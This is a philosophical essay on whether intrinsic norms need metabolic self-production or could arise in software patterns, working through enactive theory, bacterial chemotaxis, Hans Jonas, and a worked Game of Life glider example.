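# Whether norms of one's own require metabolism or can arise in software

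## What it means for a system to have norms of its own

A norm, as the term is used here, is a standard by which something can succeed or fail. A thermostat set to 20 degrees fails when the room stays at 15, and a bacterium fails when it swims into a chemical that dissolves its membrane. The thermostat's standard comes from the person who set the dial. If that person had wanted 15 degrees, the same device in the same room would be working perfectly. But a dissolving membrane is bad for the bacterium whatever anyone wants, because the bacterium stops existing, and much of what it does, such as taking in sugar and repairing itself, serves to keep it in existence.

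Philosophers and theoretical biologists disagree about what accounts for this difference, and about whether anything other than a living body could be like the bacterium in this respect. They mostly argue within the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch founded in 1991. It starts from how living things keep themselves going rather than from information processing. The interest in norms came later. Barrett's *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* traces it to a 2002 paper in which Andreas Weber and Varela, inspired by the philosopher Hans Jonas, read purposes into the theory of self-producing systems.

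A system has a *norm of its own*, or intrinsic norm, if some standard of success or failure follows from what the system is and does, and not from what a designer or user wants of it. An *assigned norm* is a standard that someone else sets for the system, such as a thermostat's target temperature or a language model's training objective. Engineers adjust a language model until it does well on a loss function, a number that measures its error, and *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) calls that function completely extrinsic to the model's operations. A norm also requires that failure be possible. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) points out that planets cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, so a planet in a regular orbit is not following a norm.

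Not everyone agrees that even a bacterium has norms. *Living systems* describes how the enactive approach and the autopoietic theory of the biologist Humberto Maturana differ on whether a scientific description of living things should refer to purpose and value. The dispute over software is among people who think it should.

### How a system keeps itself going

*Metabolism* is a body's use of outside matter and energy to rebuild itself, as when a bacterium turns sugar into new membrane. Anything that metabolizes is *far from equilibrium*: it lasts only as long as energy or matter keeps flowing through it. A flame is also far from equilibrium, but a stone is not. In *self-production*, which Maturana and Varela call autopoiesis, a network of processes makes the components that keep the network going, including its boundary. The standard example is the cell. *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy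 as closure through category theory* (Hirota, Saigo and Taguchi, 2023) describes the cell as a loop in which the membrane creates the conditions for the metabolic reactions inside it, and the reactions produce the membrane's components.

*Operational closure* keeps the circular dependence but leaves out the chemistry. *The Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson 2012; often cited by its print date, 2014) defines it through a procedure in which a scientist observes a number of processes and interferes with them one at a time. Some interventions only alter another process, as when a new thermostat setting makes the room warmer or cooler. Others stop it, as when unplugging the air conditioning ends temperature regulation. If interfering with process A makes process B stop or disappear, A is an *enabling condition* for B, and the scientist draws an arrow from A to B. A set of processes is operationally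 closed if every process in it has at least one arrow coming from another process in the set and at least one going to another process in the set. A cell's membrane and its reactions pass this test. The air conditioning doesn't, because the electricity supply enables the cooling but the cooling doesn't enable the electricity supply.

A closed network can still depend on things outside it. A plant would die without sunlight, but the sun doesn't need plants, so it falls outside the plant's closed network. According to Di Paolo and Thompson, closure also exists independently of the observer. A scientist chooses what to observe and will miss a cell's loop if she never looks at the membrane, but the loop is still there.

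Their second requirement is *precariousness*. Without the enabling relations that the closed network establishes, a process in the network "will stop or run down". Di Paolo and Thompson use the word for this dependence on the other processes, not for the eventual decay of all material things.

A process in a closed network doesn't necessarily stop when it loses the network's support, so a closed network isn't necessarily precarious. Suppose process A supports B, B supports C, and C supports A. Each process supports another and is supported by another, so the ring is closed. Now add X, a backup generator outside the ring that starts only when the ring has stopped and supplies only B. While the ring is running, X is off and B depends on A. If the ring's support is removed, X starts and B continues for as long as X has fuel, so B is not precarious. If we delete X, and no other outside support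 can take over for any of the three, the ring becomes precarious, although the dependencies among A, B and C are unchanged. A diagram of current dependencies therefore can't establish whether a network is precarious, because that depends on what would happen in the circumstances created by the network's absence.

Di Paolo and Thompson give the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by a fixed rule. Each cell may stay in a resting state because the cells around it do. They regard this circular dependence, or closure, as trivial, presumably because nothing in such a grid tends to run down, since the rule applies at every step whatever the cells are doing.

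Definitions of precariousness vary somewhat. Hirota and colleagues restate it as the condition that the entire system cannot exist if any of its enabling relations ceases to hold. This is stricter than Di Paolo and Thompson's account, which allows a process to have several enabling relations when only some of them are necessary. The looser version seems better, because bacteria can lose many of their reactions and live.

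Di Paolo and Thompson call a system *autonomous* if it is both closed and precarious. A candle flame might qualify under this definition. Its heat vaporizes the wax, the burning vapour gives off the heat, and neither process would continue without the other. Yet few people want to say that a flame does well or badly by a standard of its own. One reply is that the flame makes no boundary and so doesn't produce itself. Another is that it lacks *adaptivity*, Di Paolo's term for a system's capacity to monitor its own self-maintaining processes and regulate them when conditions get better or worse. Thompson (2011) holds that minimal self-production cannot ground norms without adaptivity.

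### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde tried to define an agent without using words like "goal" and "action", which most earlier definitions had left unexplained. They arrived at three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient.

*Individuality* requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by continually rebuilding its own membrane. A table, a lamp, a computer and some paper, by contrast, make up one "workplace" only for a person who finds it useful to group them.

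*Interactional asymmetry* requires that the system be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Write S for the state of the system, E for the state of the environment, and Q for the conditions that constrain how they affect each other. The coupling itself is symmetrical:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

The asymmetry comes from a further equation, Δp = H(S), where p is a part of Q and the equation holds only during some interval of time. This means the system can change some of the conditions of its interaction with the environment, which the environment typically does not do. Their example is a diver on a cliff. A few muscle movements take the diver from solid ground into free fall, and gravity causes nearly all the motion after that, but the dive is still an action, while slipping off the same cliff is not.

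*Normativity* requires that the system regulate its interactions according to norms that its own organization generates. The dispute over software is about this condition, and three examples help to separate it from the other two conditions. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremors, but the tremors follow no norm of that person's. When a cat warms her kitten, the warming satisfies a norm of the kitten's, since the kitten has to stay within a certain temperature range to live, but the mother is the one acting. So a system can have norms of its own without being an agent at that moment. A bacterium whose metabolism steers its swimming meets all three conditions.

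Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) and Thompson disagree about whether a system needs regulation to have norms. For Barandiaran and colleagues, a closed and precarious organization is enough, because some conditions let it continue and others would end it. Their definition includes regulation as a separate requirement. Thompson holds that a system has no norms without regulation. The two accounts therefore differ over a very simple cell that produces itself but cannot detect trouble or respond to it. Things can go well or badly for this cell on the 2009 account, but not on Thompson's.

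### The metabolic view and the habit view

The *metabolic view* holds that norms of one's own require material self-production far from equilibrium. Jonas is its main philosophical source and Thompson its best-known recent defender. On this view, only a body that must constantly replace its matter to keep from dispersing has something at stake, and success and failure are defined by that task. A program on an ordinary computer has no such task, so its standards are assigned norms, however elaborate its behaviour. This would change only if the computer began to rebuild itself.

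The *habit view* holds that self-sustaining patterns of activity have norms that do not reduce to those of metabolism. A *habit* here is a pattern of sensing and moving that strengthens what produces it each time it is performed, and fades if it is not performed. Habits support, trigger and constrain one another, and many of them together form a *network of habits*, in which the failure of one can threaten the rest. The main statement of the view is *Sensorimotor Life* (Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran, 2017). *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (Barandiaran and Rama, 2025) uses the self-maintenance of such systems to explain what a goal is. In an example from Barandiaran and Almendros, a philosopher struggling to get a sentence right is trying to meet a norm that comes from being a philosopher and that would be hard to derive from the needs of the philosopher's cells.

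Someone can hold the habit view without accepting that software has norms of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros hold it but conclude that ChatGPT generates no norms, partly because its operation is not precarious.

The two camps share most of their theory and several of their authors. Di Paolo wrote the definitions of closure and precariousness with Thompson, the conditions for agency with Barandiaran and Rohde, and the book on habits with Buhrmann and Barandiaran. His chapter with Thompson even allows that a body need not consist exclusively of biochemical or physiological processes. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions for agency don't mention being alive. Both sides accept that a system with norms must be able to fall apart and must be doing something to prevent it. They disagree about whether precariousness requires matter that could fall apart, or whether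 a pattern of activity that could fall apart is enough.

This is also why the dispute extends to computers. Di Paolo and Thompson call precariousness an unavoidable aspect of materiality. A programmer can write a function that makes a variable decay, but in their view this only approximates precariousness, and they suspect that full autonomy may require a material system whose own processes are precarious. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), however, argue in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems* that a physical Turing machine, a working version of the simplest general model of a computer, can satisfy operational closure, and they briefly suggest that someone could design a precarious one.

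The dispute is over *software-level precariousness*, the condition of a pattern in a running program that would cease, whatever happened to the hardware, unless its own activity kept renewing it. Candidates include single programs and *AI collectives*, which are groups of AI agents whose interactions form a lasting pattern that might count as a system in its own right.

### Four questions to put to a case

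1. What would perish? The answer has to name a particular process or pattern. Pulling the plug on a computer ends everything running on it, which shows that the programs depend on electricity and leaves open whether any pattern among them was precarious while the power was on.

2. What renews it? If the system's own activity does, the system may be precarious in the required sense. If something outside would keep the pattern going anyway, like the generator in the diagram, it isn't.

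3. Who fixed the conditions under which it perishes? A programmer can write a line that deletes a file after ten idle minutes, and the file can then come to an end, but on terms that the programmer chose. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish three types of fragility, which they call systemic, processual and thermodynamic, and argue that each depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition from the outset and which emerge and so need upkeep. How much hardwiring a norm of one's own can tolerate is one of the harder points between the two views.

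4. Does anything in the system respond to the danger? This is Thompson's requirement of adaptivity. A candle flame would perish, and its own heat renews it, but nothing in the flame changes course when the wax runs low. The thermostat responds promptly to a cold room, and the cold room is no danger to the thermostat.

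## A bacterium swimming toward sugar

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is a rod about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims by rotating its flagella, thin filaments that stick out through its membrane. When the flagella turn in coordination, they form a propeller and the cell moves in a fairly straight line, called a run. When they lose coordination, the cell tumbles on the spot and ends up facing a new, largely random direction. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells through a microscope in 1972 and found that runs lasted about a second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second.

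The cell cannot steer toward sugar, but it can change how long it swims before it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. As it swims, it senses whether the concentration of sugar is rising or falling. If the concentration is rising, the cell delays its next tumble, and if it is falling, the cell soon tumbles. Runs toward the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, and over many runs the cell drifts up the gradient. According to Thompson's *Living Ways of Sense Making* (2011), bacteria of this kind can detect around fifty chemicals. Sugars and amino acids attract them, while acids and heavy metals repel them.

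While it swims, the cell also rebuilds itself. It breaks sugar down for energy and building material and uses both to make proteins, nucleic acids and membrane lipids. In a rich broth *E. coli* can divide every twenty minutes, making about as much new material in that time as it started with. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, draws on the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr to explain how the parts of this process depend on one another. Enzymes are chains of amino acids that work only once folded into the right shape, and they fold correctly only in a fluid of the right composition. Transport proteins in the membrane maintain that composition by letting nutrients in and waste out, and the cell needs working enzymes to make both the transport proteins and the membrane. Thompson notes that if someone breaks the cell open, its contents diffuse into a molecular soup.

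All four questions have fairly clear answers here. The cell can die, and its own reactions renew it. Nobody chose the conditions under which it dies, and it changes how it swims as those conditions approach. Defenders of the metabolic view also claim that this self-renewal explains why sugar is good for the bacterium. Thompson points out that nothing in the structure of a sucrose molecule makes it food, since it is food only in relation to a cell that can live on it.

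### Jonas on metabolism and machines

The philosopher Hans Jonas based an account of life on this rebuilding in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). The molecules in a bacterium come and go, so the bacterium can't be any particular set of them. The pattern of rebuilding is what lasts. Unlike a stone, an organism persists only by exchanging its matter. This gives it a kind of freedom, since it doesn't depend on any one molecule, but also a need, since it must always find more. Jonas called the combination "needful freedom".

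In Thompson's reading, an organism in this condition exists only through its own activity, which it has to keep up in surroundings that change and may become harmful. Because it must keep renewing itself, some events favour its continuation and others don't. Jonas thought need also gives even the simplest organism a relation to the future, because a cell running short of sugar depends on sugar it has not yet reached.

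A wave is also a pattern that moves through changing matter. Jonas replied that a wave is only the movements of the water, so a complete description of those movements would leave nothing out, whereas an organism is a new kind of thing. Thompson doesn't accept this contrast. He follows the philosophers Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Gilbert Simondon, who treat waves, bubbles and crystals as real wholes too. Thompson and Jonas both deny that a wave has norms, but Thompson's reason is that a wave doesn't regulate its exchanges with its surroundings, and this reason would apply equally to a pattern that was not a wave in matter.

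Jonas's argument about machines comes from a 1952 essay on cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, which Norbert Wiener had named four years earlier. The cyberneticists described devices that correct their own course as "teleological mechanisms", and some of them hoped to explain the purposes of animals this way too. Sachs (2022) reconstructs Jonas's reply in the draft paper *Naturalized Teleology*. If a human pilot steers a torpedo, the purpose of hitting the ship belongs to the pilot. If a regulator replaces the pilot, taking signals from sensors and adjusting the rudder, it has no purpose of its own, because it is another mechanical part and, like the others, cannot resist its own decay. Jonas also denies that the purpose passes to the torpedo as a whole, because the torpedo finds the ship through feedback but does not need anything.

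The torpedo example convincingly shows that feedback is not enough for purpose. A torpedo blows itself up when it succeeds, so its success can hardly serve its own continuation. But because a torpedo does nothing to keep itself going, materially or otherwise, the example doesn't show whether a system that did keep itself going would need a metabolism to have a purpose.

### From life and death to better and worse

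Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, connected Jonas's account with the theory of self-production. Kant had described organisms as natural purposes, things whose parts produce one another and the whole. He thought that people can't understand organisms without the idea of purpose, but that this idea belongs to the way people judge organisms and not to the organisms themselves. Weber and Varela observe that biologists have mostly followed him and regard purpose as something the observer adds. They argue instead that a self-producing system really has a purpose, which is to continue existing, and that its surroundings have value for it because they help or hinder this.

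Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, accepted the project but argued that self-production alone could not support it, because a system either produces itself or doesn't. Suppose two cells are in water with very little sugar, and each has enough reserves for another hour. The first cell only produces itself. Its network of reactions stays intact until its reserves run out and it dies, so until then nothing is wrong by the standard of self-production, and the cell has no reason to swim anywhere. The second cell also has adaptivity, so it registers that sugar is getting scarcer and starts to search while it still has reserves. Both cells can live or die, but only the second can be in a situation that is getting worse.

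Barandiaran and Moreno, in *Adaptivity* (2008), add that such a cell needs a regulatory subsystem partly decoupled from the rest of its metabolism. *E. coli* has one. Metabolism makes its receptors and signalling proteins, but these can change how often the cell tumbles without digesting anything themselves. The decoupling also means that the signal can be wrong. Methyl-aspartate, a chemical relative of the amino acid aspartate, attracts *E. coli* although the cell can't feed on it. A bacterium that swims toward methyl-aspartate is doing what its receptors cause it to do, so calling this a mistake requires some standard other than the receptors' response. Metabolism supplies that standard, because the bacterium gets nothing to eat. This seems to me a strength of the metabolic view, since many accounts of purpose have trouble explaining how a simple system could be in error.

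Thompson uses another example to distinguish metabolism from self-production. Chemists have made vesicles, small bubbles of membrane, that promote the formation of their own membrane and repair ruptures in it. Thompson counts these as minimally self-producing. But they lack what he means by metabolism, a network of reactions that makes its own components, and so they can't adjust to their surroundings as bacteria do. The philosopher Margaret Boden has pointed out that people also use the word "metabolism" more loosely, and a vesicle that builds itself from outside material metabolizes in some of those senses, though not in Thompson's. The vesicles don't settle whether something other than a metabolic network could support adaptivity, because they contain nothing else that might support it.

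Barrett doubts that adaptivity can supply all the distinctions between better and worse that the theory needs. In Di Paolo and his colleagues' definitions, the basic standard is staying within the limits of survival. A cell with reserves for two hours and a cell with reserves for ten both meet that standard, so it ranks neither above the other. A defender can answer that the second cell is further from those limits. But then "better" just means "less likely to die". That may be enough for a bacterium, but Barrett thinks it very doubtful that such a negative standard can account for creativity or enjoyment.

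### The argument in premises

None of these authors states the argument in quite the following form, but it puts their claims together.

1. A bacterium exists only as long as it keeps rebuilding its body from matter and energy that it takes in.
2. The bacterium does the rebuilding itself, so its existence is at stake through its own doing, and it changes how it swims as its prospects improve or worsen.
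3. A system has norms of its own if its existence is at stake through its own doing and it can detect and respond to changes in its prospects. No other system has them.
4. Only material self-production puts a system's existence at stake through its own doing. (This is the premise that excludes software.)
5. A program on an ordinary computer does not materially produce itself.

It follows that the bacterium has norms of its own and the program does not. Without premise 4, it still follows that the bacterium has norms of its own, but nothing follows about software. Defenders of the habit view reject premise 4 because they think a pattern of activity above the level of metabolism can also depend on its own activity to continue.

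Few people would dispute premises 1 and 5. Someone might question the words "its own doing" in premise 2. The philosopher Donn Welton has suggested that the sugar controls the bacterium as much as the bacterium controls its approach to the sugar, since the gradient draws the cell into a certain rhythm of running and tumbling. Thompson agrees that influence runs both ways, but replies that the bacterium adjusts the terms on which the two affect each other, while its environment typically doesn't. That seems enough for premise 2, which requires only that the bacterium contribute to its own survival, even if it isn't in sole control.

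### The candle flame

A candle flame also keeps itself going far from equilibrium, and premise 3 excludes it only because it doesn't respond when the wax runs low. But suppose an engineer fits a gas flame with a heat sensor that opens the valve wider whenever the flame shrinks. The flame still sustains its own burning, and the apparatus responds when the flame weakens. Hardly anyone would conclude that the flame has a norm of its own, so the premises seem to attribute norms to too many things.

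Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio's book *Biological Autonomy* (2015) offers a way of excluding it, which Sachs defends as an answer to Jonas's doubts about circular causes. Their central term is *constraint*, meaning something that limits how a process can go. A wick constrains burning by bringing the melted wax to one place. An enzyme constrains chemistry by channeling molecules into one of the many reactions they might undergo. A system has *closure of constraints* if each of its constraints depends on at least one other and has at least one other that depends on it. Matter and energy still flow in and out, so the closure holds only among the constraints that direct the flow.

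The bacterium's enzymes, membrane and transport proteins fit this definition. The candle flame did not make the wick or the candle, and it is using both up. The gas flame did not make its sensor or valve either. Moreno and Mossio say that an organism takes over some of the conditions of its own existence, whereas a flame's are already in place.

Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, argues that defenders of the metabolic view need this definition rather than the older one, operational closure among precarious processes. She thinks the older definition leaves out how an organism's structure and activity depend on each other. The structure directs the flow of energy, and the energy rebuilds the structure, which would otherwise disintegrate for good. In her view, only a system of this kind has its own existence as the goal of its operations.

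Nave mainly criticizes the free energy principle, neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that living things last by minimizing surprise, or roughly, by keeping their inputs close to what they expect. She objects that this reduces living to a kind of stability that pendulums have too. A machine has fixed parts and fixed rules, whereas an organism depends on replacing its parts and on changes in its behaviour that nobody could list in advance. In her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025), according to the New Books Network's summary, she directs the criticism at the whole cybernetic tradition, which explains both guided missiles and animals through feedback.

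Closure of constraints handles both the flame and the engineer's improved flame, but it is less clear that it explains purpose. Sachs concedes that it may describe the kind of circular causation that purposes rest on without explaining how purposes arise from it. The boundary between flames and cells may also be less sharp than the definition suggests. Froese, Virgo and Ikegami (2014), in *Motility at the origin of life*, simulated chemical reactions that form self-producing patches. The patches have no membrane, but they stay together, move and behave adaptively. If such patches formed in a real dish, defenders of the metabolic view would have to take them seriously as borderline cases, yet they would dismiss the simulated patches at once, even though these behave the same way. Closure of constraints, taken only as a pattern of dependence, doesn't justify treating the two differently, so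 the justification has to come from the requirement that the constraints be physical things that decay and take work to rebuild.

### Whether Jonas projects human concern onto cells

Jonas wrote that "life can be known only by life." He argued that people recognize organisms because they are organisms themselves and know need from their own experience. He did not believe that physics or chemistry could establish that organisms have purposes. He imagined a mathematician who knows all the laws of physics and the course of every particle. This observer would see matter passing through a region of space and would have no reason to single out the bacterium as one thing with needs.

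Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward accuse Jonas of antiscientific anthropomorphism because he begins with what is true of human beings and extends it to everything alive. Scientists generally avoid talk of purpose and valuing in describing the rest of nature, and *Living systems* raises the question of what would justify an exception for organisms. A hungry person knows that food matters to her, but it doesn't follow that sugar matters to a bacterium, which has no nervous system and which Thompson himself does not consider conscious.

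Hverven and Netland replied in 2021 that Jonas isn't arguing by analogy from his own case. On their reading, people first come across inwardness in others, through concrete meetings between living bodies, and this gives them a sense of their own. That may well be true of our relations with parents and dogs, but it is harder to apply to a bacterium, which people see only through a microscope. The impression of an inner life can also be wrong. Jaeger, who agrees with Jonas that a machine's purposes come from the people who make or use it, warns that human beings evolved to see agency everywhere and are easily fooled by language models. If the impression is unreliable with language models, it is weak evidence that cells have an inner life.

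Jonas's text also allows a different defence, which begins with metabolism. Something must make the bacterium the same individual while its matter changes. If we can understand this only by thinking of the bacterium as holding itself together for its own sake, then concern is already part of the idea of metabolism, and we don't need to project it onto the bacterium. This defence requires that there be no other explanation, and Jonas doesn't give an account of what keeps an organism the same that would rule out alternatives. Closure of constraints looks like one such alternative, because it explains the cell's unity by how its parts maintain one another, without mentioning concern.

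Sachs concludes that enactive science should base its case on organization and leave out Jonas's appeal to experience. This is probably the safest position, but it deprives the metabolic view of an argument. Jonas could say that we know from the inside what it is to be alive and have no such knowledge of programs. If the case is based on organization, the question is whether a program could have the relevant organization, and being alive gives us no special insight into the answer.

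### From needs to norms

If all of this is right about how bacteria work, a bacterium will perish unless it eats. But that only describes what will happen, and it doesn't follow that the bacterium ought to eat. A puddle will dry up unless it rains, and nobody thinks a puddle in a drought is failing at anything.

Defenders can point out that the puddle does nothing to stay wet. In an organism, an activity such as taking in sugar helps maintain the system that carries it out. If the activity stopped having this effect, both the system and the activity would soon end. Mossio and Leonardo Bich (2017) hold that purpose in nature consists in this circular dependence. The philosopher Mark Bickhard uses the same idea to explain error, and Bishop and Nasuto (2026) adopt his account in *From Maps to Metabolism*. On Bickhard's account, a representation is correct if acting on it helps keep the system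 far from equilibrium, and incorrect if it doesn't. If we treat the receptor signal as a simple representation of food, the bacterium that swims toward methyl-aspartate has made an error.

In this modest sense, "ought" implies only that what the bacterium is and does sets a standard it can fail to meet. It doesn't imply that anyone has a reason to keep the bacterium alive, and a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic does it no injustice. Such a standard is enough for a norm of the bacterium's own, so I think the objection fails against the modest version of the view.

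Weber and Varela seem to go further, interpreting self-maintenance as self-affirmation. Barrett questions whether precariousness justifies this, since a thing might depend on its own activity to exist without valuing its existence. Organisms that sacrifice themselves pose another problem. A honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder has failed by the standard of its own survival, yet it seems odd to say that the bee did badly. Jaeger treats such cases as exceptions and explains most of them by the benefit to offspring and relatives. That may correctly explain why bees sting, but it introduces a standard that doesn't follow from the individual bee's metabolism.

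The modest version also covers more cases than defenders of the metabolic view may like. In a passage about simple replicators in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett argued that anything that can stave off its own dissolution brings its own good into existence. Some events are favourable to it and others are not, whether or not it can recognize them. Nothing in the passage requires a metabolism. If standards arise wherever something keeps itself from falling apart, then metabolism matters for the case against software only because of premise 4, which needs its own defence.

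### Recent arguments about AI

In one such defence, Jaeger argues that an algorithm always works on behalf of a person or organization that supplies its instructions, objectives and data. Even a language model's very general task, completing phrases, comes from its developers. An organism's basic goal is to go on living, and nobody gave it that goal.

Jaeger is right that a training objective is an assigned norm, and nobody in this dispute denies it. But the origin of a goal can't disqualify software, because the bacterium inherited its receptors from ancestors that natural selection had shaped, and Jaeger accepts that goal-directed behaviour often comes about this way. His argument works better as a claim about how each system operates now. The bacterium continually makes and remakes the constraints that direct its activity, whereas a program's instructions and computing environment stay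 fixed whatever the result of the calculation.

He also argues that a cell lacks the separation between software and hardware that engineers build into computers. Engineers keep the two as separate as they can so that one machine can run many programs, and so that programs can be written without regard to the machine's physical details. In a cell, the genes code for the enzymes that copy and read them. The enzymes must also fold before they work, and no gene specifies the folding, which depends on the physical state of the whole cell. Jaeger thinks that putting a program in a robot makes no difference as long as an ordinary digital computer runs it.

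This is probably the best support for premise 4, because it explains why a program's failures usually do it no physical harm. A processor is as sound after a failed calculation as it was before. But the argument shows only that a program does not put its hardware at stake. Someone who believes in software-level precariousness thinks a pattern within the running program is at stake, and the soundness of the processor has no bearing on whether that pattern survives.

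Jaeger grants that programmers can reproduce the dynamics of self-production. They have done so in cellular automata for decades, and researchers including Mossio have expressed closure in the lambda calculus, a formal system in which operations can rewrite the rules of a program. Jaeger thinks even a self-producing simulation is very unlikely to capture everything an organism can do. He also makes strong predictions about what AI will never achieve, but a system's abilities are a separate question from whether it has norms. A system could outperform people at every task without having a norm of its own, and bacteria have norms despite their limited intelligence.

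Bishop and Nasuto reach a similar conclusion about programs in a paper mainly about consciousness, where they call their position metabolic physicalism. They argue that hunger matters to a living body because of how its metabolism is organized, not because an interpreter assigns it importance, and they refer to Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) for a longer treatment. As evidence they cite *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that contracts less readily after repeated mechanical stimulation. Rajan and colleagues (2026) traced this learning to calcium signals and chemical changes in receptors on the cell's surface. This is good evidence that a cell can learn without a nervous system, but much weaker evidence that learning or having norms requires a metabolism, because it only concerns how one organism learns.

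They also make a stronger claim about closure than Jaeger does. Relying on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and his student Aloisius Louie, they hold that a system has closure completely or not at all, and that gradually adding mechanical parts could not produce it. If so, a program could not gradually become like a bacterium in this respect. But the proof concerns Rosen's mathematical definition, and one still has to show that real cells satisfy the definition and that no running program does. The lambda-calculus models Jaeger mentions are at least a reason for caution about the claim that no program does.

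Much of Bishop and Nasuto's case rests on the claim that computation depends on an observer, because people decide which voltages count as 1 and 0. Kanai (2026) objects that the voltages in a computer affect one another however people label them, so the causal organization of a running machine is as real as that of a cell. Bishop and Nasuto answer that two systems could share the same causal organization and still differ, because one of them metabolizes and therefore has a real stake in its own future. This answer only repeats premise 4, so it gives no new reason to anyone who doubts that premise. They allow that a non-biological system could qualify if it physically carried out the right kind of self-maintenance. A robot that rebuilt its own body out of scrap metal might therefore pass their test, while a perfect simulation of *E. coli* would not.

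## A glider in the Game of Life

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway invented and Martin Gardner popularized in *Scientific American* in 1970. Nothing in it has a metabolism, yet some of its patterns keep themselves going and can come to an end. Nobody has a perfect simulation of a bacterium to examine, but these patterns are small enough to work through with a pencil.

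Each cell of the grid is either live or dead, which are only names for two states. It has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At every step the same rule applies to all cells at once. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and any other live cell dies. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and any other dead cell stays dead. After someone chooses the starting pattern, the rule determines everything that follows.

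The *glider* is a pattern of five live cells. If we write each position as (column, row) and number the rows downward, one of its phases has live cells at (1,0), (2,1), (0,2), (1,2) and (2,2). Four steps later, the same shape reappears one cell further along the diagonal. On an otherwise empty, unbounded grid, this cycle repeats forever.

### Removing one cell

Suppose we delete (1,0) before the first step. The table lists the live cells with and without the deletion.

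| Step | Undisturbed glider | Glider without (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,0) (2,1) (0,2) (1,2) (2,2) | (2,1) (0,2) (1,2) (2,2) |
| 1 | (0,1) (2,1) (1,2) (2,2) (1,3) | (2,1) (1,2) (2,2) (1,3) |
| 2 | (2,1) (0,2) (2,2) (1,3) (2,3) | (1,1) (2,1) (1,2) (2,2) (1,3) (2,3) |
| 3 | (1,1) (2,2) (3,2) (1,3) (2,3) | (1,1) (2,1) (0,2) (3,2) (1,3) (2,3) |
| 4 | (2,1) (3,2) (1,3) (2,3) (3,3) | no change from step 3 |

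In the undisturbed glider, the dead cell at (0,1) has three live neighbours, (1,0), (0,2) and (1,2), so it becomes live at step 1. Without (1,0) it has only two, so it stays dead. That is the only difference between the two columns at step 1, but the glider doesn't recover from it. At step 2 the damaged pattern is a solid block two cells wide and three tall. The two middle cells each have five live neighbours, so they die at step 3, while the dead cells on either side of them, (0,2) and (3,2), each have three and become live. This leaves a beehive, a ring of six live cells around two dead ones. Every live cell has exactly two live neighbours and no dead cell has exactly three, so the beehive never changes.

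If we delete (1,2) instead, the grid is empty after two steps. In both cases the glider is gone, but the program keeps applying Conway's rule to every cell and the processor still works. So in at least one clear sense, something in software can perish while the hardware is fine, and whether it continues depends on what its own parts are doing.

The beehive complicates this, because it is fragile too. If we delete its leftmost cell, the remaining five become three, then two, and then none. It looks as inert as a stone, but its live cells keep one another live just as the glider's do. Anyone who thinks the glider has a norm of its own because its parts sustain one another must also say whether the beehive has one.

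### The glider as a self-producing system

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, proposed in 2004 that the glider could serve as a toy model of self-production. The components are the states of the cells, and the processes are applications of Conway's rule that produce a live cell, destroy one, or keep a cell as it is. Beer also counts the dead cells next to the live ones as part of the glider. They have to be dead for the glider to reach its next phase, and they form a kind of boundary.

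Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, traced which of these processes make which others possible. For a glider that may meet other live cells, they found 352 processes with 5,912 links between them. All but 32 of the processes both depend on others and support others, as operational closure requires. The exceptions involve cells that the glider leaves behind as it moves, which Beer and colleagues treat as waste.

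Beer and colleagues did this work to distinguish two ways a model organism can die. Usually the modeller sets a limit from outside, for example by declaring a model cell dead when some chemical falls below a certain concentration. They call this an extrinsic viability constraint. An intrinsic one follows from how the system is put together. That a glider ends if it loses (1,0) follows from Conway's rule and the glider's shape. Nobody wrote it into the program, and we had to work through the steps to find it. Gliders also form without anyone placing them, in grids that start from random patterns. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer explains changes in their number over time by the rates at which they form, persist and break up.

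In 2014 Beer worked out what each of the 16,777,216 possible arrangements of the 24 cells around a glider would do to it in one step. Ignoring rotations and reflections, a glider has two shapes, and 99.57 percent of the arrangements destroy one while 99.87 percent destroy the other. The survivable arrangements fall into six classes, according to the glider's shape and orientation afterwards. Beer suggested that the destructive arrangements are "bad" for the glider and the others "good" (scare quotes in the original), and that these categories exist only because the glider does.

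This is close to saying that the glider has a norm of its own. Thompson would object that the glider lacks adaptivity, since nothing in it registers that its situation is getting worse. Beer doubted that adaptivity has to be a separate requirement. An encounter that leaves the glider intact may still change its shape, and its shape affects which later encounters it survives. He took this to mean that the glider implicitly values its situations differently.

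That seems too generous. The bacterium's changes of course tend to take it toward sugar, whereas the glider's turns don't tend to take it away from danger. An arrangement that turns a glider in one shape can destroy it in the other. Beer and colleagues also point out that whether a glider continues depends partly on a second, outer ring of 32 cells, which it cannot sense. They rightly add that an organism needn't detect the limits of its own viability if it can detect something correlated with them, as *E. coli* detects sugar. But the glider can't detect any such substitute, so on Thompson's account it has no norms. On Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 account, which requires only a closed and precarious organization, the answer depends on whether the glider is precarious.

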